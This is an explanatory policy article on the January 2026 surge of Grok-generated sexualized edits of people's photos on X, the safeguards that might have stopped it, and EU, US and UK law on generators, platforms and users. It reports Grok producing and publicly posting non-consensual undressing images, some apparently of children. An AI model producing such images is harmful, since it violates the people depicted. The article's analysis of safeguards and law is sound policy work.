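Checking the photo and the instruction probably matters most. A generator usually can't tell whether the person in an uploaded photo agreed to an edit. X had better information than most services because it knew which account had posted the photo and which had requested the edit. If the two differed, X could have refused any edit that removed clothing, or asked the person who posted the photo for consent. The 35 attorneys general asked for something similar. People could still have saved a photo and uploaded it themselves, but this rule would have stopped the simplest form of abuse, which was requesting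 an edit in a short reply to a stranger's photo.

A check on finished images would have been the next chance to stop them. A detector that looks only for exposed body parts lets a bikini through, so the company may have had a working nudity filter that missed most of these pictures. But journalists sorted half a million of the images with two AI models, so a broader check was technically possible. It would have blocked some harmless holiday pictures, though such mistakes are easier to accept for edits of other people's photos than for every picture on the service.

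Public posting made Grok different from other tools that can undress people. An ordinary generator shows its picture to one user, who then has to decide to share it. Grok generated and posted the picture in one step, and the victim's friends and followers could find it under the original photo. Sending the edited picture privately would have slowed its spread and stopped users from copying each other's requests, though they could still have made such pictures. X was also slow to remove the images. Of those in the CCDH's sample that seemed to show children, 29% were still on X on January 15, and even after X removed a post, the picture remained available at its direct URL.

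The company was also slow to react to a surge it could hardly have missed. On January 6, X's head of product announced record engagement without mentioning the images, and the first restriction came two days later.

### Duties on makers, platforms and users

Before 2025, most laws on intimate images dealt with the person who shared them. Newer laws also cover the platform that hosts the images and, in the EU, the company that makes the generator.

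| | Maker of the generator | Platform that hosts images | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Must not offer a system without reasonable safeguards | Must have a way to report illegal content and must act on reports | Depends on national criminal law |
| United States, federal law | No specific duty to build in safeguards against fake images of adults | Must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request | Commits a crime by publishing an image or threatening to |
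| United Kingdom | Further legislation announced in January 2026 | Must assess and reduce the risk, and remove illegal images | Commits a crime by making, requesting or sharing an image |

### The European ban

The EU's AI Act has banned AI-generated "non-consensual sexual and intimate content or child sexual abuse material" since December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban covers systems built for that purpose and general image generators offered without reasonable safeguards against such images. A company in Grok's position therefore couldn't defend itself just by saying that its users had broken the rules.

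The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €700 million.

The Act regulates companies and people who provide AI systems or use them professionally. It doesn't cover a teenager who edits a classmate's photo at home, which is a matter for national law. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to publish fake images that show someone in sexually explicit activities without their consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm.

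One objection to the European standard is that "reasonable" doesn't specify which checks a developer should install or what failure rate is acceptable. Zero can't be required, because even OpenAI's layered checks let a few sexual images through. The standard is harder to apply to open-weight models, because users can delete the filters and undo the safety training. If reasonable safeguards have to survive that, few open models could comply, but otherwise someone could release a model with safeguards that take minutes to remove.

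The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) predate the ban and deal with the Act's earlier prohibitions, but they indicate how the Commission thinks about misuse. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission expects providers to build in safeguards, exclude prohibited uses in their contracts, and give appropriate information to the businesses that use their systems. These measures must be appropriate, feasible and proportionate to the system and the circumstances. The businesses must not bypass the safeguards.

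This replaces one flexible word with three, but it does suggest comparing a company with what others manage to do. By that measure, Grok in January 2026 would be easy to judge, since three competitors refused the prompts it accepted. The comparison is less useful for a small developer or a new kind of product with no obvious competitor. A fixed list of required checks would give developers more certainty, but it would go out of date, and a company could implement every item while ignoring a new form of abuse. A published range of acceptable failure rates on a standard test would be more useful than either, provided testers can legally run the test.

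### The American removal duty

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law from May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, or to threaten to do so. It covers AI-made images that a reasonable viewer couldn't tell from real ones. The maximum sentence for publishing is two years in prison if the image shows an adult and three if it shows a minor.

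The second part of the law applies to platforms that mainly host users' content. Once a victim sends a valid request, the platform has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, which took effect in May 2026, four months after the surge on X.

The law would have helped less in January than its name suggests. It defines intimate images by nudity, sexual acts and sexual fluids, so it doesn't cover an ordinary bikini edit. Victims also have to find the images before they can request removal, and a new edit of the same photo isn't an identical copy. A generator that posts automatically can publish many more images in the 48 hours a platform has to act on a request. At the CCDH's estimated average of 190 sexualized images a minute, Grok would have produced about 547,000 more in that time.

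The Grok case also raises the question of who published the picture, which the law may not have been written to address. The user asked for it, but the company's own account posted it. If only the user counts as the publisher, the criminal part of the law does not cover the company. The removal duty applies to X in either case, but it is less clear whether a standalone image app counts as a platform for users' content.

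State laws fill some of these gaps. California's order to xAI cites the state's laws on child sexual abuse material, non-consensual sexual images and unfair business practices, according to *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, from the California Attorney General's Office. The laws on unfair business practices can apply to a company's conduct even if nobody prosecutes a user.

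### British law

Sharing an intimate image without consent, whether real or fake, has been an offence in Britain since January 2024. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added the offences of creating such an image of an adult and asking someone else to create one. The government brought these into force in early 2026, after the Grok images had spread. A user can therefore break the law without showing the image to anyone, even in an app whose results stay private. The law was already stricter for images of children, since making an indecent one has long been a crime.

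The British definition is also wider than the American one. It includes people in their underwear or in see-through clothing, so it covers many more of the pictures that Grok made. It is less clear whether it covers a picture of someone in an ordinary bikini, although a sexual pose could bring the picture within the law.

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to reduce that risk, and remove illegal content when they learn of it. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Lawfare reports that Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X in January 2026 and that the government announced plans for more legislation the same month. The Act mainly covers search engines and services where users share content with each other, so it fits Grok's public account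 on X much better than a standalone image generator.

Victims can also sue. Jess Asato, a member of Parliament, has sued SpaceX over sexualized images of her that users generated with Grok. The company denies the claims and argues that AI-generated content can't breach a person's right to privacy if it is obviously fictitious. If the court accepts that argument, victims would have a weaker claim when viewers know the picture is fake.
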